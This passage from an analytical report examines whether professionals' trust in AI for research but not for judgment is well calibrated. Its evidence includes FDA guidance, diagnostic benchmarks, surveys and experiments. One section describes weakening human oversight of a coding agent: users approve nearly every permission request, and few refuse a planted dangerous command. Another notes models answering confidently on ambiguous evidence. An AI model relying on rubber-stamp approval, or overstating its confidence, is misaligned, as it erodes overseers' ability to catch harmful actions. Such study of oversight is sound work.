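| Supports time-critical decisions | Not exempt | No longer fails the third criterion for this reason |
| Could encourage automation bias | Counted against exemption under the third criterion | Removed from the discussion of that criterion |

Latham & Watkins' *FDA Issues Updated Guidance Loosening Regulatory Approach to Certain Digital Health Tools* explains that the 2022 requirement that software offer several options was ostensibly meant to keep it from replacing clinical judgment and to reduce the risk of automation bias. A doctor who might simply accept a single recommended treatment has to choose when the software offers three.

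Critics of the old rule also had a good argument. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, they said it forced developers to offer an artificial choice when clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option. If a patient has one suitable treatment, adding two poor ones to the screen gives the doctor more to read and does little to show whether the first is right. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA Commissioner Makary presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. They add that the FDA didn't seek public comment and that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

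The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", so developers will probably have to decide in advance when a patient has only one reasonable option. That is a clinical judgment, and they could easily get it wrong for a patient with several illnesses, because the usual treatment for one illness may make another worse. The doctor might notice the mistake, but would have no list of alternatives to prompt them.

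JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA dropped both time pressure and automation bias as factors in deciding whether software merely supports a professional. Dropping time pressure is harder to justify if the exemption depends on independent review. If checking a recommendation takes ten minutes and an emergency patient needs treatment in two, the doctor can see the sources but can't use them in time. The FDA could still take urgency into account under the fourth criterion, which still requires software to enable independent review.

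Other tools are easier to check. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA is more accepting of software that analyses a radiologist's findings and drafts a summary for the patient's report. The radiologist has just examined the scan and can compare the draft with those findings.

Covington also notes that the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the statute on single recommendations. Software that gives only one recommendation may still legally be a medical device, but the agency has chosen not to enforce the rules against it. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) goes further, saying such software can now count as exempt. The difference matters to developers because an agency can withdraw a promise not to enforce a rule more easily than Congress can change a law. The FDA has already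 changed its position quickly once. In January 2025 it rejected a petition against the earlier guidance and defended some positions that it relaxed a year later, according to Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things New FDA Updates Flip Expectations for the Med Tech Industry*.

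## Whether the distrust of AI judgment is well calibrated

A professional who won't let AI make a judgment may believe that AI judges less accurately than an expert, that it is worse at judging than at finding information, or that its errors of judgment are harder to catch. Surveys tend to cover all three beliefs with a single question about trust. The table compares the professions using some of the best available measurements. Cells are empty where no good measurement exists.

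| Profession | Mostly trusts AI with | AI's retrieval errors | AI against expert on judgment | How easily people catch errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Summaries of research and records | Summaries of notes: 3.45% omissions, 1.47% hallucinations | Hard diagnoses: AI 83% right, physicians 36% | A routine test can confirm some diagnoses, but not all |
| Dermatologists | | | Exam questions: AI 87.5% right, physicians 70.8% | Physicians resisted 64.6% of wrong advice when they had started out right |
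| Radiologists | | | Chest X-rays: AI more accurate than 78% of radiologists | Many chest conditions have no definitive test |
| Judges | Legal research | | Choosing which state's law applies: AI 100% right, judges 52% | Looking up a case takes minutes, but many rulings have no agreed answer |
| Lawyers | Research and case summaries | Research answers: 20% inaccurate (lawyers 29%) | | Invented cases are easy to catch, misread ones hard |
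| Scientists | Literature review, coding, writing | Searches for studies: 17–29% missed | | Code can be run at once, but a research direction may take years to test |
| Software engineers | Self-contained code | | | Tests catch many bugs but few design flaws |

These figures come from very different tests, so a higher percentage in one row doesn't mean that AI is better at that profession's work.

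AI search can miss a substantial share of relevant studies. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system on finding the studies included in 100 published medical reviews. The system found between 71% and 83% of them, while the human baseline found 14% to 23%. A scientist could reasonably prefer the AI search but would be wrong to treat its results as complete.

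AI is similarly uneven at extracting data from studies. *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis* (Macnamara, 2026) reports that eight language models took less than an hour in total to do work that would take a person more than 6,500 hours, but their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the variable. In *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (Sollini, Pini and colleagues, 2025), people did better than language models at writing a whole medical review.

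### Three different reasons for distrust

The belief that AI judges less accurately than experts has the least support. AI did better than experts in all four professions where the two were compared directly, although the cases were prepared in advance. Nobody has comparable figures for settling a lawsuit, choosing a research direction or designing a large program, so distrust of AI in those tasks may or may not be justified.

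There is better evidence that AI is worse at judging than at finding information. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, scored ten models on both. Every model correctly answered at least 97% of the multiple-choice questions about medical guidelines. The researchers also gave the models 365 laboratory reports without stating the clinical problem, and awarded points for each step towards a recommendation.

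| Step | Average share of points |
|---|---|
| Identifying the relevant clinical information | 77.0% |
| Doing the calculations | 39.2% |
| Finding the medical evidence that fits | 16.5% |
| Applying the evidence to the patient | 36.6% |
| Making a recommendation | 16.0% |

The models were much better at reading the report than at recommending what to do. But they scored almost as badly on finding the right evidence, which is also a retrieval task. They had trouble whenever they had to work out for themselves what to look for. Strict marking explains part of the low score, because the models had to name a source as well as state the rule.

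No physicians took the test, so it can't show whether they would have made better recommendations. The models also triggered fewer than 5% of the penalty points for dangerous errors. Their recommendations seem to have been incomplete much more often than unsafe.

The third belief, that errors of judgment are harder to catch, is consistent with the same study. Three physicians graded one model's answers against detailed criteria, and they agreed least on whether it had applied the evidence correctly. Their kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance and equal 1 when agreement is perfect, were 0.48 to 0.69 for applying the evidence and 0.64 to 0.81 for finding it. A busy doctor without written criteria would probably find errors of judgment even harder to catch.

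An expert's errors of judgment are just as hard to catch as an AI's, so the difficulty of catching errors isn't a sufficient reason to refuse AI's help. That difficulty matters mainly because it stops people from learning how often the expert or the AI is wrong.

### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how experts combine an AI's judgment with their own. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients, and varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that estimates the probability of each abnormality from the X-ray alone. No test could establish the truth for most of these abnormalities, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement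 with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but they did not become more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI never had, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average conceals two opposite effects. Predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists updated their estimates. In simplified form:

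log(final odds) = b × (AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. It should count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. Someone who combined the two correctly would then have b = d = 1.

In the model that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of b = 0.26 and their own a weight of d = 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality has a 50% chance of being present, and the AI adds new evidence that favours it by four to one. The radiologist should now put the probability at 80%, but with b = 0.26 the estimate rises only to about 59%.

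Giving good evidence too little weight wastes some of its value but doesn't explain why predictions sometimes did harm. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who has already dismissed a faint shadow may become worried again when the AI gives a 30% probability, even if the AI is reacting to the same shadow.

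Most of the radiologists underused the AI even though they had a favourable view of it, so stated distrust doesn't explain much of the underuse. In a survey at the end of the study, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. The AI would take the cases it was confident about, and radiologists would take many of the others. For one common abnormality, the AI would decide roughly half the cases alone even if missing a diagnosis were extremely harmful. These results may not apply to a chatbot that explains its reasoning, because CheXpert gave only probabilities.

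*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports that participants in a separate experiment also relied too much on their own first assessments, even though the AI was often more accurate.

Evidence from hospital practice is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 scans during the introduction of an AI system that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the system was reliable, or they may have started to check it less carefully.

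When radiologists had diagnosed a clot but the AI had not, both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms, although treatment could have dissolved some clots in the meantime, and the figure covers only patients who had another scan.

### What people add to AI's decisions

Results outside radiology are similar. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

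The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people chose between fixed options and the combination fell short by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, the combination was ahead by 0.19, though this gain could be due to chance. The distinction between decision and creation tasks differs from the one between judgment and retrieval, since writing a legal brief is a creation task that requires plenty of judgment.

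It mattered even more who was better alone. The combination gained 0.46 when people were better than the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. Two tasks from the same set of experiments illustrate the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, leaving the final decision to professionals helps most when their judgment is better than the AI's. The table's medical and legal comparisons call into question whether it is.

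Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, have since built a successor that covers only generative AI and updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* reported 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. They trailed whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. That second comparison uses only 171 results, because few researchers tested the AI alone.

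Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This does not necessarily support professionals who give AI the research and make the decision themselves. The finding is exploratory, and the division of labour should presumably depend on who does each part better. On decision tasks, AI alone clearly outperformed people alone.

Some recent work is more favourable to combining people with AI. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports that people working with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than GPT-4o did alone. They also improved on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

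The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors' and AI models' diagnoses were more accurate than groups of either alone, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. Combining separate diagnoses also avoids the radiologists' problem, since no single doctor has to decide how much weight to give the AI.

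### The case for distrusting AI judgment

A high benchmark score shows that a model can find an answer somebody already knows. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that most medical benchmarks guarantee that the correct answer is among the options. Real patients come with incomplete histories and ambiguous symptoms, and sometimes the right response is to say that nobody can tell yet. When the researchers made the evidence ambiguous or insufficient, the models remained highly confident and answered anyway.

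Experts may also disagree on the answer. For *ER-Reason* (2025), emergency physicians scored how information from real patients' notes should change the likelihood of a diagnosis. Two physicians working separately gave the same score only 52.6% of the time. Their scores for the final diagnosis were correlated (0.77), so they differed more about degree than direction. But a benchmark that reduces such disagreement to one correct answer makes the task look more settled than it is.

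The way a user frames a question can also sway a model's answer, as it did in the simulations that added a clinician's misleading context. Most of the comparisons in the first table gave the AI a fixed case without a user's mistaken theory, so they can't show how often this happens in practice.

The third argument is that people who follow the same AI share its errors. Suppose each doctor misses a disease in 20% of patients who have it, independently of other doctors, and an AI misses it in 10%. If a patient sees two doctors who don't use AI, both miss the disease 4% of the time. If both doctors simply follow the same AI, they miss it 10% of the time. The AI misses the disease half as often as either doctor, but the second opinion no longer catches anything the first one missed.

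Using a different company's model may not restore much independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. This overlap was greater between more accurate models.

The same study simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, but if any were suitable, no firm would have discovered the mistake by interviewing them.

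AI models' forecasting errors also overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 in the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

People share errors too, because some cases are hard for everyone and doctors learn from the same textbooks. The 4% in the example is therefore too low for real doctors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent judges, and that there is no neutral way to set that expectation.

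### The case against the distrust

These objections describe faults in AI, but a professional who refuses its advice has to rely on human judgment, usually their own. AI's error rate should therefore be compared with the expert's, which is often high. The radiologists' decisions in the chest X-ray experiment matched the specialists' standard only 73% of the time, and the federal judges chose the correct law about as often as chance would predict. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians working alone made more than twice as many mistakes as the AI.

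Disagreement between experts also weakens the case for trusting them. If two emergency physicians score the same evidence differently, they can't both have given the best score. Patients usually see only one of them, so the disagreement goes unnoticed. A wrong answer from AI is more likely to attract attention, and the early experiments on algorithm aversion suggest that people judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's larger ones.

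The comparison should still give experts the information they would normally have. Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, and a doctor who knows the patient may have information that isn't in any record. A test that withholds this information from both sides can exaggerate the AI's advantage.

### Which tasks each case fits

Distrust of AI judgment is hardest to justify for narrow, repeated decisions where the AI has the relevant facts and researchers can measure how often it and the experts are wrong. Examples include ruling out an abnormality on a chest X-ray when the AI is confident and applying a clear legal rule to agreed facts. A professional who rejects AI advice on such tasks needs evidence, beyond years of experience, of being more accurate than the AI. Diagnosing from written cases is another example, but the results apply to real patients only to the extent that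 the written record contains what the doctor would have found out.

Distrust has better support when somebody still has to work out what the problem is. The models in Zhao and colleagues' test recalled the guidelines almost perfectly but often failed to find the one that mattered for a given laboratory report. A patient with vague symptoms and a client who doesn't know which facts are legally important present the same difficulty. Experts may also fail here, but they can ask further questions and examine the patient. There isn't yet good evidence that AI does this better outside simulations.

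Error rates can't show whether distrust of AI is well calibrated when a decision depends on values or on outcomes nobody will observe. Whether a client should accept a modest settlement depends partly on how much the client fears a trial, and nobody will see what the trial would have brought. Similarly, when a scientist turns down a research direction, nobody will see what it would have produced. Distrust of AI is reasonable in these cases, but so is some distrust of the expert, whose record is equally untested. In court, the legitimacy argument for a human decision would apply even if the AI made fewer errors.

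## Whether the division lasts as models improve

Professionals may let AI make more judgments in future for any of three reasons. They may see its record improve and conclude that it deserves more trust. They may get used to relying on it and stop checking its work, whatever its record. Or employers, competitors and heavy workloads may push them to accept its conclusions, even if they trust it no more than before. A survey of AI use would show the same rise in all three cases, but only in the first would their reliance better match how reliable the AI is.

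### How long trust takes to earn

People learn much faster from experience whether to trust AI's retrieval than whether to trust its judgment, because they can discover a false citation within minutes but may not recognize a bad decision to settle a lawsuit for months, if ever.

By a statistical rule of thumb, someone who checks n outputs and finds no errors can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. Suppose a lawyer looks up 30 AI citations a week. After ten weeks without an error, the lawyer can be fairly sure that fewer than 1% are wrong. Now suppose the AI also recommends whether to settle 20 lawsuits a year, and later events clearly prove only two of each year's recommendations right or wrong. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 10% of the recommendations are wrong would take 30 clear results without an error, which would take 15 years to collect.

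No lawyer will use the same model for 15 years. When a new version arrives, the lawyer can test its citations in another ten weeks, but the record of its judgment on settlements, which takes years to build, partly starts again. Frequent improvements therefore make it harder to learn from experience how good AI's judgment is. Published tests can partly make up for this where researchers know the right answers, as with many diagnoses.

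A good record also gives people a reason to stop checking. In the earlier example of a legal brief, looking up a citation took 5 minutes and a missed error took 500 minutes to deal with, so checking takes more time than it saves once fewer than 1% of citations are wrong. A lawyer can reasonably stop at that point, but then has no new evidence of how accurate the AI is. If the next model invents more cases, the lawyer may not find out until a judge points out a fake citation.

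### Repeated surveys of doctors and lawyers

Among US doctors, use of AI for research summaries tripled between 2024 and 2026, while use for diagnosis rose much less. A yearly survey of about 1,000 British GPs shows a different pattern. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey's first two years, and *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports the third.

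| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs who used generative AI in clinical practice | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Share of those users who used it for differential diagnosis | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Share of all GPs who used it for differential diagnosis | about 6% | 7% | 14% |

The share of all GPs who used AI for diagnosis doubled in a year, but only because twice as many used AI at all. Users were no more likely to ask it for a diagnosis than before. The survey draws a new sample each year, so it can't show whether individual GPs changed. Experienced users may have become more willing to ask for a diagnosis while cautious newcomers kept the average down.

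In 2026, 28% of GPs who used AI asked it for possible diagnoses and only 12% had it summarise patients' records, so they were not simply using it for judgment only after every other task. Among these users, 47% of locums, who fill in at other doctors' practices, used it for diagnosis, compared with 21% of GP partners. Perhaps locums use it more because they have fewer familiar colleagues to ask, much as the German trainees turned to AI when working alone.

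GPs' expectations changed little between the first two surveys. According to *General practitioners' opinions of generative artificial intelligence in the UK*, the share who thought AI would improve information gathering rose from 56% to 57%, and the share who thought it would improve diagnostic accuracy rose from 40% to 44%.

Lawyers' use of AI has grown faster than their enthusiasm for it. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), the share of law firm attorneys using AI at least three times a week rose from 27% in 2025 to 47% in 2026. Among these heavy users, the share who felt positive about AI fell from 73% to 51%, and most of the rest were neutral. About two-thirds of that fall could be due to new people joining the group, rather than anyone losing enthusiasm. If the original heavy users were still 73% positive, and the newcomers were as positive as lighter users had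 been in 2025 (38%), the new average would be about 58%.

Other surveys have found different results on how lawyers feel about AI. Ironclad's *State of AI in Legal* (2026) found that the share of legal professionals who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 65% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, then rose to 92% in 2026. However, Ironclad sells contract software, and people can believe AI is worth using without feeling positive about it.

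The tasks lawyers give AI have hardly changed. Thomson Reuters reported that 74% of legal professionals who used AI in 2025 used it for research, 77% for document review, 74% for summaries and 59% for briefs or memos. A year later, the NY Daily Record (2026) gave figures of 80% for research, 74% for document review, 73% for summaries and 59% for briefs or memos, though the samples may differ. These categories describe documents, not decisions, so a lawyer's answers would stay the same even if she went from asking AI to tidy a memo to asking it what the memo should conclude.

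### Coding agents and the habit of approving

Records of what people do can show changes that surveys miss. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, originally asked users to approve each action, such as running a command, unless they changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they have completed. Newer users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, but by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

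Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that users shift from approving every step, which leaves little need to interrupt, to letting Claude work alone and stepping in when it goes wrong.

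Users' reasons for interrupting Claude partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. But another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users also interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone, so not all interruptions are a sign of careful supervision.

However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users give Claude much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. They left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Without knowing which turns contained mistakes, we can't tell whether they stepped in at the right moments. People who dislike the tool also tend to leave before 750 sessions, so some of the difference between new and experienced users may come from who stays rather than what they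 learn.

Some of the change seems to come from people seeing AI perform better. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But growing trust doesn't closely follow the release of better models. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out.

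Later data point more towards habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission. A careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every command was safe, so Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The share who refused was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

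The testers may have been less careful than engineers working on their own code. A mistake in the test environment would do them no harm, so under the checking rule no check was worth their time. People who had clicked through 50 requests may also have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic had a reason to publish the result, since it was replacing these approvals with an automated check. Still, a clearly dangerous command takes only seconds to read, so a sensible wish to save time is unlikely to be the only reason for the fall to 5%.

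Users gave plans more attention than single actions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out an action. Some rejections may only mean that the user wanted another version. But the gap fits the rules Anthropic's engineers described in 2025, under which they kept planning and design for themselves. Users may be giving up control of individual steps while keeping control of the direction. This works for mistakes that develop slowly, such as a poor design, but a user can't interrupt a command that deletes a database in half a second.

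### Recruiters given a better or worse AI

The checking rule implies that people will put in less effort as AI becomes more accurate. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide whether each applicant's mathematical ability was high enough for an interview. The applications used data from an international skills survey, so Dell'Acqua knew each person's actual score.

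Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, right about 85% of the time, or practically perfect. Dell'Acqua told these recruiters roughly how accurate their AI was, and they received feedback on the first 12 applications. The table shows results for the other 32. Dell'Acqua reports most of these results as differences from the group without AI, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics. The table adds these differences to that group's average.

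| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% |

Recruiters with the better AI followed it more and spent less time on each application than those with the worse one. But recruiters without AI spent about as long as those with the better AI, so the experiment doesn't show that good AI made people lazier. The worse AI may equally have made people work harder, perhaps because they stopped to think when they disagreed with it.

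The effect on accuracy is weaker than many retellings suggest. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.5). Recruiters with the worse AI did better only on a ten-point scale that also reflected their confidence, and that result was borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the adjustments). Dell'Acqua's own figures don't support a popular book's claim, quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI.

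Collins also notes that Dell'Acqua told recruiters that one AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". This wording may have affected recruiters more than the percentages did. Each recruiter also worked with only one AI for about an hour, so nobody observed whether the same person would relax as an AI improved over months.

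Dell'Acqua explains the risk with a model in which a recruiter can either trust the AI or make the effort to find the right answer. The recruiter always makes the effort if the AI is useness and never does if it is perfect, and is always right in both cases. With an AI between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes trusts advice that is wrong, so a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions.

This result depends on Dell'Acqua's simplifying assumption that effort produces the right answer. In the experiment, recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. Collins draws the opposite lesson from the same data, that the AI, which was 85% accurate, would have done better without the recruiters. Losing effort matters most where the expert can still catch what the AI misses, and does less harm where the expert is less accurate than the AI even when trying hard, as in several of the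 medical comparisons.

### Detection rates when doctors work without AI

Routine use of AI could also weaken the skills people need to disagree with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

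In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they performed without AI. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off.

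Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long each doctor spent examining the bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to drop back anyway.

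Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. The difference was not significant after adjustment, but it is hard to explain by a loss of skill that appears only when AI is off. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, although these are so rare that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

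The study therefore gives reason for concern but doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed. If routine use does have this effect, professionals may find it hard to take back a task they have handed to AI, even if the AI turns out to be worse than they thought.

### Pressure from employers and competitors

People can also start relying on AI without changing their minds about it. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026), a survey of more than 700 lawyers, found that competition was the main reason law firms adopted AI. A firm whose rivals quote lower prices has less paid time for checking. In the checking rule, this raises the cost of a check, c, without changing the error rate.

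In *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), 22 US recruiters who used generative AI described similar pressure. One said that using AI more was becoming a corporate goal for every department. Others were trying to cope with a flood of applications, many of which they believed job seekers had written with AI, and they used AI to filter out those job seekers.

British GPs seem to have felt less of this pressure. In the 2025 survey, only 11% said their employer had encouraged them to use generative AI, and 95% said their employer had given them no training in it. At least until then, GPs who used it for diagnosis had probably chosen to do so themselves.

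Software companies can move the boundary too, by changing a default setting. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans started in auto mode, where an automated check reviews actions and the user no longer approves each one. Users could switch back, but those who did nothing gave up a decision they had made many times a day. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

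### What keeps a person in charge

Some reasons for leaving decisions to people, such as liability, don't depend on how accurate AI is. In the Law360 survey, firm lawyers worried most about incorrect information from AI, and next about malpractice claims. But liability is a concern in finding information as well as in making judgments. LexisNexis' *AI and the redesign of legal work* counts legal research among the high-liability tasks for which British lawyers prefer specialist tools, which LexisNexis sells.

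The fear of being sued can now make doctors reluctant to follow AI advice, but it could later push them towards it. If most doctors come to consult AI and it is usually right, a patient could argue that ignoring it was careless.

Licensing is a firmer barrier because only lawmakers and professional regulators can change who may legally prescribe a drug or represent a client in court, however good models become. But a licensing rule usually controls who takes the formal step, and a doctor can sign a prescription without having done the thinking behind it.

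Professional identity is more flexible. In the 2026 survey, 59% of GPs expected AI to change their role substantially but leave them central to care, and 10% saw it as a potential competitor. Of those with a view on how AI might affect their skills, 48% thought it could affect diagnostic problem-solving, but only 6% said the same of empathy and 4% of physical examination. If AI takes over more of diagnosis, GPs may come to see examining and reassuring patients as the core of their work.

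People may then keep the tasks AI can't do, whether or not they do them well. Some recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study said their real contribution was sensing who would fit the company's culture. They relied on "gut instinct" and "vibe checks", partly because they no longer trusted polished CVs. Surati and colleagues warn that this could increase bias, since judgments about cultural fit are a well-known source of it.

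Clients and patients may also want a person to be responsible. When GPs were asked how patients would react to AI taking over routine tasks, 53% expected mixed reactions, 22% negative and 17% positive, though these are doctors' guesses about patients. It also matters what clients want from the responsible person, since a signature may be enough for those who only want someone to complain to.

### Human decisions in form and in substance

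A person can still sign the diagnosis, ruling or job offer after the AI has in practice taken over the judgment. The division of work lasts in substance only if that person has the information, time and knowledge to reach a different conclusion, and does so when the AI is wrong.

How often someone overrules the AI doesn't show whether they are judging its advice carefully. Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is wrong on five. One doctor studies every case and rejects exactly those five. Another rejects five at random to avoid seeming careless. Both follow the AI 95% of the time, but the first gets every case right and the second gets only about 90 right. To tell the two doctors apart, we would need cases with known answers.

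A person can also lose control of a decision before making it, which is harder to detect. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues, "We don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions in hiring." Yet the same recruiter used AI to turn conversations with managers into interview questions and scoring guides, and rarely changed them much. Other recruiters had AI summarise the interviews. Surati and colleagues call AI an "invisible architect" of these decisions because it shaped both the criteria and the information recruiters used to apply them.

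Another recruiter could "almost blindly" pass along the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved, but still felt in control as the person responsible. All 22 recruiters already used generative AI. The researchers could not tell whether different summaries would have led to different hires, because that would require giving recruiters different AI summaries of the same interview and comparing their choices. Full transcripts were often available for checking the summaries, but one recruiter said it was "very uncommon" for anyone to read them.

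## What selective trust does to the work of human oversight

Professionals who let AI do the research but make the decision themselves spend less time searching and a larger share of their time checking. They also base their decisions on material they did not gather. A lawyer who finds ten useful precedents by hand may read fifty others along the way and learn from them what the other side might cite. If an AI finds those ten instead, the lawyer has to check them without that background.

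Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, and collected 936 examples of that use. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025) describes a shift from gathering information to verifying it. One participant, a lawyer, found that AI invented material to support whatever point he was making, so he spent "valuable time" checking it by hand.

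Participants said AI reduced the effort of recalling or retrieving facts in 72% of the examples where this applied, and increased it in only 4%. For evaluating the quality of the work, the figures were 55% and 16%. Checking therefore became a larger share of the job, though participants usually did not find it harder than before.

Participants reported thinking critically in only 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with roughly half the odds of thinking critically. People who were confident in their own ability were more likely to think critically. When explaining why they hadn't, or what stood in the way, 83 participants mentioned trusting or relying on AI, 58 mentioned trouble inspecting its answers, often because they didn't know the subject, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. A sales representative with a daily quota used AI to save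 time and had little chance to "ponder over the result". Eleven participants thought checking was not their job, and one of them left it to another part of the team.

The survey doesn't show whether confidence in AI caused people to think less, or how many errors they missed. Lee and colleagues noticed that some participants confused making less effort with thinking less critically.

### Forty statements in a memo

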